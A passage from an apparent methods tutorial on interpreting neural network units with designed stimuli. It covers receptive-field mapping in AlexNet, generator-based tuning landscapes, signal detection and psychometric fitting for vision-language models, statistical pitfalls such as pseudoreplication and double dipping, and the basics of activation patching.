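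Felsen and Dan's argument has a counterpart for neural networks, with training data in place of evolutionary history. If a classifier was trained on a public collection such as ImageNet, researchers can look through every training image, and they will find few isolated white bars on black backgrounds. Such a bar is off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the network receives in normal use. Training adjusted the network's units to be useful on photographs, so a unit's response to the bar may be a by-product that has little to do with what the unit does on photographs. The argument is harder to apply to models whose developers keep the training data secret.

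Rust and Movshon's argument applies unchanged to neural networks. A researcher who has all the training images still can't tell from them whether a feature responds to fur or to dogs if the two nearly always appear together. But some of the practical difficulties disappear, because they can test an explanation on 50,000 photographs in minutes. It therefore makes sense to use designed stimuli to choose between explanations, then check whether the chosen one predicts activations on photographs that weren't used to choose it.

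The second step needs many images. *Linking normative models of natural tasks to descriptive models of neural response* (2017) points out that natural stimuli with the same value of one property, such as speed, differ from each other far more than typical laboratory stimuli do. The standard error of the average activation is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the activations and $n$ is the number of images. If $s$ is five times as large for photographs as for drawings, the researcher needs 25 times as many photographs for the same precision.

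### Mapping receptive fields with bars

Physiologists often locate a cell's receptive field by moving a bar or a spot of light around until the cell responds. In a University of Washington thesis, *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fu (2023) tested how well this method works in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18. A network's design determines the largest region of the image that could affect a unit, and Fu wanted to find the part of that region that matters in practice.

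The experiment used 33,984 black or white bars, which varied in length, thickness, orientation and position. For each unit, Fu kept the bars that produced more than half of the highest response and added them up, weighted by the response $r_i$:

$$M(\lambda) = \sum_{i:\; r_i > r_{\max}/2} r_i\,B_i(\lambda)$$

Here $B_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if location $\lambda$ lies inside bar $i$ and 0 otherwise.

For comparison, Fu made a reference map from the 100 pieces of photographs that excited the unit most. The method was guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each rectification. Fu compared the two maps in three ways:

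| Measure | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Compares the maps pixel by pixel | Too high when both maps are mostly black |
| Overlap | Area that both fields cover, divided by the area that either covers | Zero for all separate fields, however far apart |
| Distance between centres | Finds the centre of each field, for example by fitting a Gaussian bump | Unreliable when a field has several separate parts |

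For example, if both fields are squares 10 pixels wide and one lies 5 pixels to the right of the other, they share 50 pixels and together cover 150, so the overlap is 0.33.

For the regions that excite a unit in AlexNet's second layer, the horizontal positions of the centres correlated at 0.81. In deeper layers, the correlation fell quickly and the overlap also declined. VGG16 showed a similar decline. In ResNet18, agreement varied from layer to layer without a clear trend.

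The falling correlation is partly misleading. In AlexNet's deeper layers, nearly all the reference maps were centred near the middle, and a correlation is low when there is little variation to predict, even if the errors are small. But the centres of the bar maps were widely scattered, and the overlap measure doesn't have this problem, so the decline looks real for AlexNet and VGG16.

Fu checked the reference maps by covering parts of the same photographs with small squares of noise and measuring how much the activation changed. The maps were almost identical to those from guided backpropagation. But both methods use photographs that strongly excite the unit, so they show which region matters in those photographs. If the region depends on the stimulus, a map made with bars could be correct for bars but inaccurate for photographs.

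The bars failed partly because they barely excited many units. In AlexNet, the best black or white bar usually produced less than half the average response to the ten best photographs, and some units had no positive response to any bar. This fits the AlexNet experiment with simple shapes, where the gap between responses to shapes and photographs was also much larger in the deepest layers.

Colour explained some of the errors. Unit 50 in AlexNet's third layer responds to a magenta spot near the middle of its field, but mapping with black and white bars placed its field on the right. Mapping with coloured bars located it correctly. On average, though, agreement declined with depth in much the same way when Fu used coloured bars.

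### Changing one property of a realistic image

Instead of drawing a stimulus from scratch, a researcher can take a photograph and change one property. Fu did this with colour by rearranging the red, green and blue values of 1,000 photographs in all six possible orders. The colour rotation index is

$$\mathrm{CRI} = \frac{\text{average standard deviation across the six versions of a photograph}}{\text{standard deviation across the original photographs}}.$$

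An index near zero means colour hardly affects the unit. Units with a high index tended to respond more to coloured bars than to black and white ones, but the index didn't predict which units the bars could map correctly.

Rearranging the colours in a photograph leaves every outline in place, whereas two different photographs also differ in their outlines. But the edit can make objects look unfamiliar, for example by turning grass purple or skin green. A unit's activation might then fall because the network no longer recognises the object, even if the unit isn't selective for a particular colour. Grey areas don't change, because their red, green and blue values are equal. Smaller shifts in colour would make the objects less unfamiliar, and the researcher can also recolour only the object or only the background.

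Rendering gives more control because a graphics program builds a scene from a list of settings, such as the object, its angle, the lamp's position and the background. To test whether a unit responds to a mug's handle, the researcher renders the mug with and without its handle, keeping every other setting the same, then repeats the comparison with many random combinations of the other settings. If the unit does respond to the handle, removing the handle should lower the activation in nearly all of the comparisons.

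Rendered images can be indistinguishable from photographs, according to *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*, a Vision Sciences Society symposium on the dispute over artificial and realistic stimuli. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) used about 200,000 rendered images to map the predicted responses of cells in visual area V4.

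Some properties still change together because of the physics of the scene. Turning the mug also changes its outline, highlights and shadow. The program could leave out the shadow, but the image would then look less natural. The library of objects can also add confounds, for instance if all the mugs with handles are glossy and all those without are matt. Other researchers avoid objects. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (2025) uses motion clouds, which are moving textures that contain a controlled range of orientations rather than the single orientation of a grating.

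### Images from a generator

An image generator is a network $G$ that turns a list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$, called a code, into an image. A small change to the code usually changes the image slightly, so a researcher can vary a complex picture almost as smoothly as they can vary the angle of a bar.

The researcher first searches for a code $\mathbf{z}^*$ whose image strongly excites the unit. They then choose a direction $\mathbf{v}$, generate images at several steps along it, and record the activation $f$ of each:

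$$r(\alpha) = f\big(G(\mathbf{z}^* + \alpha\mathbf{v})\big)$$

Equal steps in the code can change the image by very different amounts, so it helps to space the steps by a measure of how different the images look.

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, describe a neuron's responses to all possible images as a landscape, where height is the strength of the response. A tuning curve is a slice through this landscape. For neurons in monkeys, the slices around the best images they had found were smooth and bell-shaped.

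The shape of a slice depends on where it starts. Suppose the response along some direction is a bell curve with its peak at $\alpha_0$, and the researcher tests values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 1. If $\alpha_0 = 0$, they will see the whole peak. If $\alpha_0 = 2$, they will see only a rising slope and may conclude that more of the property always increases the neuron's response.

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, found this pattern in monkeys. When the initial search had raised a neuron's firing rate, 52% of the curves that showed a significant effect were bell-shaped and 12% were ramps. After unsuccessful searches, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% were ramps. The two groups came from different sessions, so differences between the neurons may explain part of this gap. With a network, a researcher can extend the range until the activation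 falls on both sides, or until the images stop making sense.

#### Changes that leave the activation the same

The landscape also contains contour lines, along which the image changes but the response doesn't. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, extracted these contours from the responses of neurons in monkeys. One neuron preferred a reddish round object, and along a contour around the peak, the object changed through the colours of the rainbow but stayed round. Along most contours, though, the image changed in ways that were hard to describe in words.

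This limits what a list of nuisance variables can achieve. If the code has $d$ numbers, holding the activation at one value normally removes only one degree of freedom and leaves $d-1$. The generator that Wang and Ponce used has a code of 4,096 numbers, so there are 4,095 independent directions in which a small change leaves the activation almost the same. Finding one such change is therefore unremarkable. A claim that a unit's activation doesn't depend on colour needs evidence from many different objects and starting points.

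Wang and Ponce also examined units in a version of the classifier ResNet50. They searched for images that produced a given activation but looked as different as possible from the unit's best image. Searches from random codes ended further from the best image than searches that started there, about 1.5 to 1.6 times as far in some middle layers and more in deeper ones. Wang and Ponce conclude that the landscape has several separate peaks. Their conclusion assumes that a search from the best image can reach every image connected to it, but some searches may have stopped too early. If they are right, a tuning curve around one peak can miss a unit's other functions entirely.

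#### How the generator affects the result

The generator introduces its own confound, because moving along one direction in its code may change several properties of the image. A direction that makes a dog larger might also put it on grass, if large dogs were usually outdoors in the generator's training photographs. The generator also limits which images the search can find.

Wang and Ponce (2026) compared two image generators: DeePSim, which mostly produces textures without whole objects, and BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of objects. At one recording site in a higher visual area, the search with DeePSim ended at a brown curved surface, and the search with BigGAN ended at a bird-like creature on grass. Both images produced about the same firing rate. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image might have concluded that the site responds specifically to birds.

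The share of successful searches depended on the brain area:

| Area | DeePSim | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In the classifiers Wang and Ponce tested, DeePSim led to higher activations than BigGAN in every layer, including the last one, whose units stand for classes of objects. They attribute this to a preference for texture. But DeePSim can reproduce arbitrary photographs much more faithfully than BigGAN, so the activations may be higher because the search had a wider range of images to choose from. The two generators also differ in design and training, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of these differences.

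Comparing the two best images can show which parts don't depend on the generator. Wang and Ponce argue that the images for one site share small local features, such as the curved edge in the brown surface and the bird's neck. The evidence is statistically significant but weak. On one measure, the average similarity was 0.414 for images from the same site and 0.397 for images from different sites, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. It is therefore best to treat a shared feature as a new hypothesis and test it, for instance by drawing the curved edge by itself.

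### Stimuli on which two explanations disagree

Researchers can also search directly for images that distinguish between two explanations of one unit, if both explanations yield numerical predictions. Ma and Peters describe a related approach by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, who looked for stimuli that best distinguish the responses of different networks.

Suppose the explanations predict activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ for an image, and the prediction errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. After observing the activation $a$, the evidence for the first explanation over the second is the logarithm of how much more probable it made that result:

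$$\ln\frac{P(a\mid 1)}{P(a\mid 2)} = \frac{(a-a_2)^2-(a-a_1)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the first explanation is right, the average of $(a-a_1)^2$ is $\sigma^2$ and the average of $(a-a_2)^2$ is $\sigma^2+(a_1-a_2)^2$. The average evidence per image is therefore

$$\frac{(a_1-a_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Doubling the difference between the predictions makes each image four times as informative. Starting from even odds, this is how many images it takes on average to reach odds of 1,000 to 1:

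| Difference between predictions | Evidence per image | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | 0.125 | 56 |
| $1\sigma$ | 0.5 | 14 |
| $2\sigma$ | 2 | 4 |
| $4\sigma$ | 8 | 1 |

Ordinary photographs of dogs are near the top of this table, because "fur" and "dogs" predict nearly the same activation for them. Random noise is no better, because both predict almost no response. The fur cushion and a hairless dog are much further down.

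The researcher can find such images by ranking a large collection by the difference between the predictions, or by altering an image step by step to increase that difference. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* (2025) used a similar approach with models that predict the responses of human brain areas. It selected images from 73,000 photographs, and generated new ones, for which the predicted responses of V1 and V4 either agreed or diverged. The results suggested that the two areas differ in their responses to fine detail and object-like shapes.

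The test should include some images for which one explanation predicts the higher activation and some for which the other does. If it used only fur cushions, a unit that responded to everything would appear to support the "fur" explanation. The researcher also has to check how well the explanation that does better fits the data, because the formula only compares the two and both may be wrong.

If images are optimised using a second network's estimate of how much fur they contain, the search may find a meaningless pattern that the second network scores as fur, so the images are worth checking by eye before use. The table also assumes that errors on different images are independent. Four pictures of the same hairless breed may all produce the same error, so they provide less evidence than pictures of four quite different animals.

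### Generating test images automatically

Researchers can automate most of this with a text-to-image generator. A language model writes prompts for images that match the explanation, images that match a rival explanation, and unrelated scenes. The generator makes several images for each prompt, and the system records the unit's activations. *Letting the neural code speak* used a version of this method on monkey neurons.

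One simple score is the probability that an image with the stated property, $x^+$, activates the unit more than a control image, $x^-$:

$$S = P\big(a(x^+) > a(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(a(x^+) = a(x^-)\big)$$

Suppose the explanation for a unit is "dogs" but the unit actually responds to fur. Generated images of dogs might score 0.95 against landscapes but only 0.5, no better than chance, against fur cushions. The explanation would pass the first test and fail the second. The share of explanations that fail therefore depends heavily on the control images, and a reported failure rate means little without a description of those images.

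The score also does not measure the size of the response. If generated images of dogs produce an activation of 0.2, landscapes produce 0, and the photographs that activate the unit most produce 10, the score is perfect even though the explanation accounts for almost none of the unit's strongest responses. The system should therefore report activations relative to those on photographs.

When an explanation fails, the generator may have left out the property or drawn it in a style that the unit doesn't respond to. To check for this, the system can write detailed descriptions of photographs known to excite the unit, generate new images from these descriptions, and measure the activations. If these images don't activate the unit either, the test can't show that the explanation is wrong.

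## Measuring thresholds and judging results

A tuning curve shows how strongly a unit responds, but not how faint a stimulus can become before the response stops being reliable. Psychophysicists measure this limit with a psychometric function, which plots the probability of a given answer against the strength of the stimulus. For a person looking for faint stripes on a grey screen, the strength is the contrast of the stripes.

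The same measurement works on a model that answers questions about images. It also works on a single unit if the researcher supplies a rule that turns activations into answers. For instance, the researcher can show the unit two images, one with stripes and one without, and count the answer as correct if the striped image produces the higher activation. Physiologists call the resulting curve a neurometric function.

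### The threshold and the slope

Researchers usually fit a smooth curve to the measured probabilities. A common choice is based on the Weibull function:

$$P(x)=\gamma+(1-\gamma-\lambda)\left(1-e^{-(x/\alpha)^{\beta}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the stimulus strength. The guess rate $\gamma$ is the probability of the answer when there is no stimulus, and the lapse rate $\lambda$ is the error rate that remains however strong the stimulus is. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the standard guess rates as 0.5 for a choice between two alternatives and 0 for a yes-or-no question, although an observer who sometimes says "yes" to a blank image has a guess rate above 0.

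The parameter $\alpha$ sets the threshold. At $x=\alpha$, the curve has covered 63% of the distance between its lowest and highest values. In a choice between two images, this point corresponds to 82% correct if there are no lapses. *Action Planning and the Timescale of Evidence Accumulation* uses 82% correct as its threshold. Other researchers use the halfway point, where $x=\alpha(\ln 2)^{1/\beta}$. Two thresholds are comparable only if they refer to the same point on the curve.

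The parameter $\beta$ sets the slope. With no guesses or lapses, raising detection from 10% to 90% requires a stimulus 4.7 times as strong when $\beta=2$ and 1.5 times as strong when $\beta=8$.

In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) built an early framework for measuring such curves in networks. For each of 1,000 classes, they took the photograph that a network classified most confidently and degraded it in 200 steps, for example by blurring it. They tested five convolutional classifiers on about 9 million images. They also used a matching task with rendered objects, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell to about 60% or lower when the objects shrank to a fifth of their original size, though their structure was still clearly visible. An average score over a test set would not have shown where the networks began to fail.

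### Separating sensitivity from bias

A high share of "yes" answers may mean that a model detects the stimulus well, or just that it tends to say "yes". Signal detection theory separates the two. It needs the hit rate $H$, which is the share of "yes" answers when the stimulus is present, and the false alarm rate $F$, the share when it is absent:

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

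The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence from images with the stimulus and the average from images without it. The criterion, $c$, measures bias and is negative for an observer who leans towards "yes".

Suppose a researcher shows a model 100 images with faint stripes and 100 without, using three different prompts:

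| Prompt | "Yes" with stripes | "Yes" without stripes | $d'$ | $c$ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 84 | 50 | 0.99 | −0.50 | 67% |
| Second | 50 | 16 | 0.99 | +0.50 | 67% |
| Third | 90 | 90 | 0 | −1.28 | 50% |

The model separates the two kinds of image equally well with the first two prompts, but outputs "yes" far more often with the first. The third prompt produces the most hits, even though the answers to it contain no information about the stripes. Judging the prompts only on the images with stripes would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

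If a model always answers "yes", both values of $z$ are infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) avoids this by using $(k+0.5)/(n+1)$ instead of $k/n$ as the proportion when $k$ of $n$ answers are "yes".

The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally with and without the stimulus. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested this in language models by plotting $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ at different criteria. Equal variation would give a line with a slope of 1, but the slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, lowering the false alarm rate from 50% to 16% raises $d'$ by 0.4 even though the evidence hasn't changed. Small differences in $d'$ between prompts with very different criteria are therefore hard to interpret.

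### How the prompt changes the answer

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Telling the models that 80% of the texts were by AI, rather than 20%, moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and $d'$ by only 0.14. Changing the order of the two possible answers moved the criterion by 0.78. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

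A model may also be biased toward one answer word. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 models whether using a tool was wise in a described situation, such as using a humidifier in a dry room. They scored each question by how much the tool would help and plotted the share of "yes" answers against that score. The slope of the curve measures sensitivity, and the score at which it crosses 50% measures the criterion.

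For 16 models, they also reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. If $\tau$ is the model's real threshold for recommending the tool and $b$ is its bias toward answering "no", the measured criterion is $\tau+b$ with the original wording and $\tau-b$ with the reversed wording. The average of the two gives $\tau$, and half the difference gives $b$. In four models, the apparent reluctance to recommend tools came mainly from the bias toward "no". The other twelve were still reluctant after this correction.

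The same approach would work with images, by asking the model both whether an image contains a pattern and whether it is blank. But the model's answers don't directly measure what its units represent. In Laubrock's experiment, simple classifiers trained on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, although the models' answers did not. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) describes a similar case with an image. The correct answer briefly became the most probable one in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and whether it remained so in the last layer depended on the opening words of the reply.

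### Contrast sensitivity

People see stripes of medium width at lower contrast than very wide or very narrow ones. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested whether eight open models that accept images and text do the same (*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025). They showed the models noise images, each filtered to contain detail of roughly one size, and asked whether the image contained a pattern. For each size, they combined 160 contrasts from 0 to 0.8 with 25 wordings of the question and used 10 noise images per combination, which gave 40,000 answers per model.

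They fitted a Weibull curve for each size and wording, and defined sensitivity as one divided by the contrast at which the model answered "yes" half the time. The correlation between a model's average sensitivity curve and the human one ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, with both extremes coming from Qwen2.5-VL at two different model sizes. No model matched both the shape and the overall height of the human curve.

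Some models' answers depended strongly on the wording. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' sensitivity estimates aren't robust, but the wording could also have changed the models' bias toward saying "yes". Their formula has no guess rate, which is correct only if a model never says "yes" to a blank image. If a wording makes the model say "yes" more often to everything, the fitted threshold falls and the model appears more sensitive. The 160 contrasts include zero, so the answers at that contrast would give the false alarm rate. Having the model choose between a blank image and one with a pattern would reduce the problem further.

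### Illusions with reversed and control versions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrow-like fins at their ends. If a model's output describes the lines as unequal, the fins may have affected it, or it may have recognised a famous figure and repeated what people say about it. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations.

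Watanabe drew 25 illusions in three versions. The normal version showed the illusion, the reversed version changed the elements that cause it, such as fins, and the control left them out. In 13 of the illusions, including the Müller-Lyer, the reversal moved the illusion to the other side of the picture. Watanabe made four drawings of each version, with different colours, sizes and positions, for a total of 300 images.

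Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, answered eight kinds of question about each image. One kind asked for the physical fact, and the other seven asked how the image looked, including one that stated the true answer first. Each model ran with and without "thinking", which lets it write out its reasoning before answering. The main experiment used three wordings of each question and 16 repetitions, and produced 460,800 answers. The published collection of 478,880 answers also includes a pilot and a preliminary check.

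When Watanabe asked for the physical fact, the share of illusory answers was 13% for Haiku without thinking and 3% or less in the other three settings. When the question stated the truth and then asked how the picture looked, it was between 71% and 89%. But that wording ("Even so, which line looks longer?") invites the model to name a side. For the 13 illusions with two sides, Watanabe therefore calculated

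$$D=\frac{n_{\text{illusion}}}{n_{\text{illusion}}+n_{\text{other}}},$$

the proportion of answers naming a side that named the illusory one. A model that always says "top" is right about the illusion in one version and wrong in the reversed one, so it scores 0.5. Sonnet with thinking scored 0.85 after hearing the truth, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 0.96. Haiku without thinking scored 0.55, so its answers hardly depended on the elements that cause the illusion.

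For the 12 illusions with yes-or-no questions, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusory answers to the control images from the share for the illusions. Without this subtraction, four would have looked like strong illusions. At least 94% of the models' answers reported motion in the controls for the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, and a spiral in the controls for the Fraser figure, though people don't see these effects in the controls. At least 90% reported a triangle in the Kanizsa controls, which don't suggest one.

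The controls and reversals rule out a preference for one side and the recall of one fixed answer for a familiar figure, but the model could still be applying a known rule. If it had learned from text that lines with outward fins look longer, it could detect the fins and answer accordingly for both versions. Watanabe concedes that the data can't separate this from an effect on the model's vision.

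### Estimates of magnitude

A threshold is the smallest stimulus or difference that an observer can detect. The psychologist S. S. Stevens studied how perceived magnitude grows over the whole range of intensities by asking people to assign numbers to stimuli. He found that their answers followed a power law, $\psi(I)=kI^{\alpha}$, where $I$ is the physical intensity and $\psi$ the reported magnitude. Doubling the stimulus doubles the answer when $\alpha=1$, but multiplies it by only 1.84 when $\alpha=0.88$.

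*A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (Yang and Chen, 2026) repeated this with GPT-5.5 for twelve ways of showing a quantity, including length, area, angle and colour. In each conversation, GPT-5.5 gave a number to a reference image and then to a second image on the same scale. Each of the twelve was tested in 48 trials, making 576 overall. Dividing the second number by the first removes $k$, so the exponent is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of this ratio plotted against the logarithm of the ratio of the quantities shown.

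| What showed the quantity | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Length, area, angle, number of lines | 0.985 to 1.001 |
| Number of dots | 0.941 |
| Brightness of a grey square, number of spikes on a shape | about 0.88 |
| Colour from one of three colour scales | −0.754 to −0.531 |

The negative exponents seem to come from how GPT-5.5 read the images, which had no legend. A follow-up test suggested that it took lighter greys to mean larger numbers, while the scale used darker greys for larger numbers. It seemed to read the two coloured scales by hue, as an angle on the colour wheel, which also reversed the order for the scale called jet. For plasma, the hues kept their order, but the angle passes 360 degrees and starts again at 0. A power law can't describe such a jump, so the exponent for plasma means little without a plot of the answers.

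Yang and Chen interpret the exponents as evidence of a built-in sensory scale, but an exponent of 1 for length would also result if GPT-5.5 reported its estimate of the length in pixels. Their pilot covers only one model, and they suggest testing others and varying the prompt.

### What counts as the sample

A deterministic network gives the same activation every time it receives the same image. Repeating an image therefore adds no information, and the sample is the set of stimuli. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) tests a network that judges which of two charts shows a stronger correlation, and simulates 100 "participants" by giving the same trained network 100 fresh sets of images. The spread between their thresholds measures variation between images, not between observers.

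RichardWebster and colleagues created variation between runs by switching off a random half of the units in two of AlexNet's layers. The results of five runs differed by up to 16.5 percentage points. This spread shows how much a result depends on particular units, but not whether it would hold for other photographs.

Models that choose their words at random, like the two in Watanabe's experiment, do give different answers to the same image. Repetition then helps to estimate how likely an answer is for that image, but not for others. With $S$ images and $R$ answers per image, the standard error of the average is

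$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_S^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{SR}},$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation between images and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation between answers to one image. Suppose a model says "yes" half the time overall, with $\sigma_S=0.3$ and $\sigma_R=0.4$. Eight images with 48 answers each give a standard error of 0.11. Treating the 384 answers as independent would give 0.026, which is correct only for 384 different images.

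This mistake is called pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) found it in 12% of papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Watanabe avoids most of it by calculating confidence intervals from variation between images and wordings rather than between single answers. But for single illusions, Watanabe treats three wordings of a question about the same drawing as independent, so those intervals may still be somewhat too narrow.

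### Stimuli and training seeds as random effects

An effect found with ten particular mugs may not hold for mugs in general. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, point out that brain imaging studies usually establish an effect only for the stimuli they tested, because their statistics ignore variation between stimuli. The remedy is to treat the stimuli as a random effect, meaning a sample from a larger population.

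To test whether a unit responds to handles, let $y_{im}$ be the difference in activation between mug $i$ with and without its handle, in a network trained from random seed $m$. The seed determines the network's initial weights and often the order of its training data. The model is

$$y_{im}=\mu+s_i+t_m+e_{im},$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect, $s_i$ is the deviation for that mug, $t_m$ the deviation for that seed, and $e_{im}$ what remains. The standard error of $\mu$ includes the variance of $s_i$ divided by the number of mugs and the variance of $t_m$ divided by the number of seeds. More mugs can't make up for too few seeds.

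The background, angle and lighting should also vary at random from mug to mug, or the result will apply only to one setting.

With only one network, the variation between seeds is unknown, and any conclusion applies only to that network. Using a few seeds gives only a rough estimate of the variation. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) trained language models from three seeds and estimated a standard deviation between seeds of 0.03, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.17. The upper end is about as large as the estimated effect of the amount of training data, 0.16. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) used 20 seeds, which allows a much better estimate. Unit 379 in one network has no particular relation to unit 379 in another, so to compare single units across networks, the researcher first has to find a counterpart using one set of stimuli, then test it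 on another set.

### Is there a signal in a classification image?

Reverse correlation always produces a map, even if the observer answered at random. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, test for this using the length of the map as a vector, $x=\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}$, where $p_i$ is the value of pixel $i$. Consistent answers select noise patterns that resemble each other, which makes the averaged map longer. They simulate 10,000 observers who answer at random to the same stimuli, and calculate

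$$\text{infoVal}=\frac{x-\text{median}(x_{\text{sim}})}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}(x_{\text{sim}})}.$$

MAD is the median distance of the simulated lengths from their median, and the constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. A score above 1.96 counts as evidence of a signal.

In simulations with 1,000 trials, the test gave a positive result for 4.8% of the observers who answered entirely at random, close to the intended 5%. It detected 97.5% of the observers who guessed on 62.5% of trials, but only 56% of those who guessed on 75%.

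To test whether a network unit's map is significant, the researcher can shuffle the activations among the noise patterns and recalculate the map each time. But a unit with untrained weights also responds consistently to its input, so with enough noise images its map will usually be significant too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. Maps from untrained networks are therefore a better comparison than maps from shuffled activations.

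### Correcting for many pixels and units

A map can be significant as a whole without showing which of its spots are real. In a colour image with 150,528 values, testing each at the 5% level would flag about 7,500 by chance. Dividing 5% by the number of tests keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but requires a value to lie about 5.1 standard deviations from zero. In a shuffling test, the researcher records the largest value in each shuffled map and accepts only spots that exceed 95% of these maxima. This is often less strict than dividing by the number of tests, because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together.

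Cluster tests look for connected regions that are larger than expected by chance, which helps when the signal is weak but widespread. Their results depend on the cutoff used to assign pixels to regions. *Cluster failure revisited* discusses how a lenient cutoff of $p=0.01$ severely increased false positives in brain imaging, and estimates that at least 10% of 23,000 published studies had used it.

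The same problem arises with units, since testing each of the 22,096 units in the AlexNet experiment at the 5% level would select over 1,100 by chance. When a few mistakes are acceptable, researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this by comparing each feature with an artificial copy that has similar statistics but no extra information about the label. It reports 129 features at a rate of 10%, so about 13 are expected to be false. That figure is an average over repeated experiments, and the true number in this list could be higher.

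### Selecting units and predicting new stimuli

If researchers choose the units that best fit an explanation and report the fit on the same images, the explanation looks better than it is. Suppose 1,000 units have nothing to do with curves, and a researcher correlates each one's activations on 50 images with the predictions of a curve explanation. The best of the 1,000 will typically have a correlation of about 0.45, but its expected correlation on 50 new images is zero.

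The reported fit is too high even when the units do respond to curves. If the true correlations average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 0.1, a unit with a measured correlation of 0.6 has an expected true correlation of 0.45, halfway between its measured value and the average.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping. In its example, researchers find no overall change in a group of neurons, then split the neurons into groups by their activity before the experiment. The neurons with low initial activity seem to become more active, which could happen just because some of them were low by chance.

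The remedy is to use one set of stimuli to write the explanation and choose the units, and another to report the fit. The most useful measure is usually how well the explanation predicts activations on the second set:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation on held-out stimulus $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the predicted activation, and $\bar a$ is the average activation. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that predicts worse than always guessing the average scores below 0. Response noise keeps even a perfect model of a nerve cell below 1, but for a deterministic unit, any score below 1 is due to the explanation or to badly estimated parameters.

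The held-out stimuli have to be really new. If ten pictures of one mug are divided between the training and held-out sets, a model can do well by learning about that mug. Laubrock therefore kept each human text and all the AI texts derived from it in the same set. Holding out whole backgrounds, sizes or types of image also helps.

A high $R^2$ can also be easy to achieve, because adding blank images that every explanation predicts correctly will often raise it. The fairest comparison is therefore between rival explanations on the same stimuli. Dong and colleagues compared their smooth curve with a simple step that depended only on whether the tool would help, not on how much. The step predicted held-out answers as well as the curve did.

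## How activation patching works and where it misleads

Designed stimuli can't show whether a unit affects the network's output. Activation patching tests this by changing the unit while the input stays fixed.

### Three runs and one score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides the method into three runs. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the model processes a prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with its stored value from the clean run. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the patched activation matters for producing that answer.

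Most patches change the answer only partly, so researchers need a graded measure. A language model computes a score called a logit for every possible next word, then converts these scores into probabilities. The logit difference (LD) is the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. The normalised effect of a patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

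For example, the clean prompt might be "The keys near the cabinet" and the corrupted one "The key near the cabinet", with these invented logits:

| Run | "are" | "is" | LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Patched | 12.5 | 12 | 0.5 |

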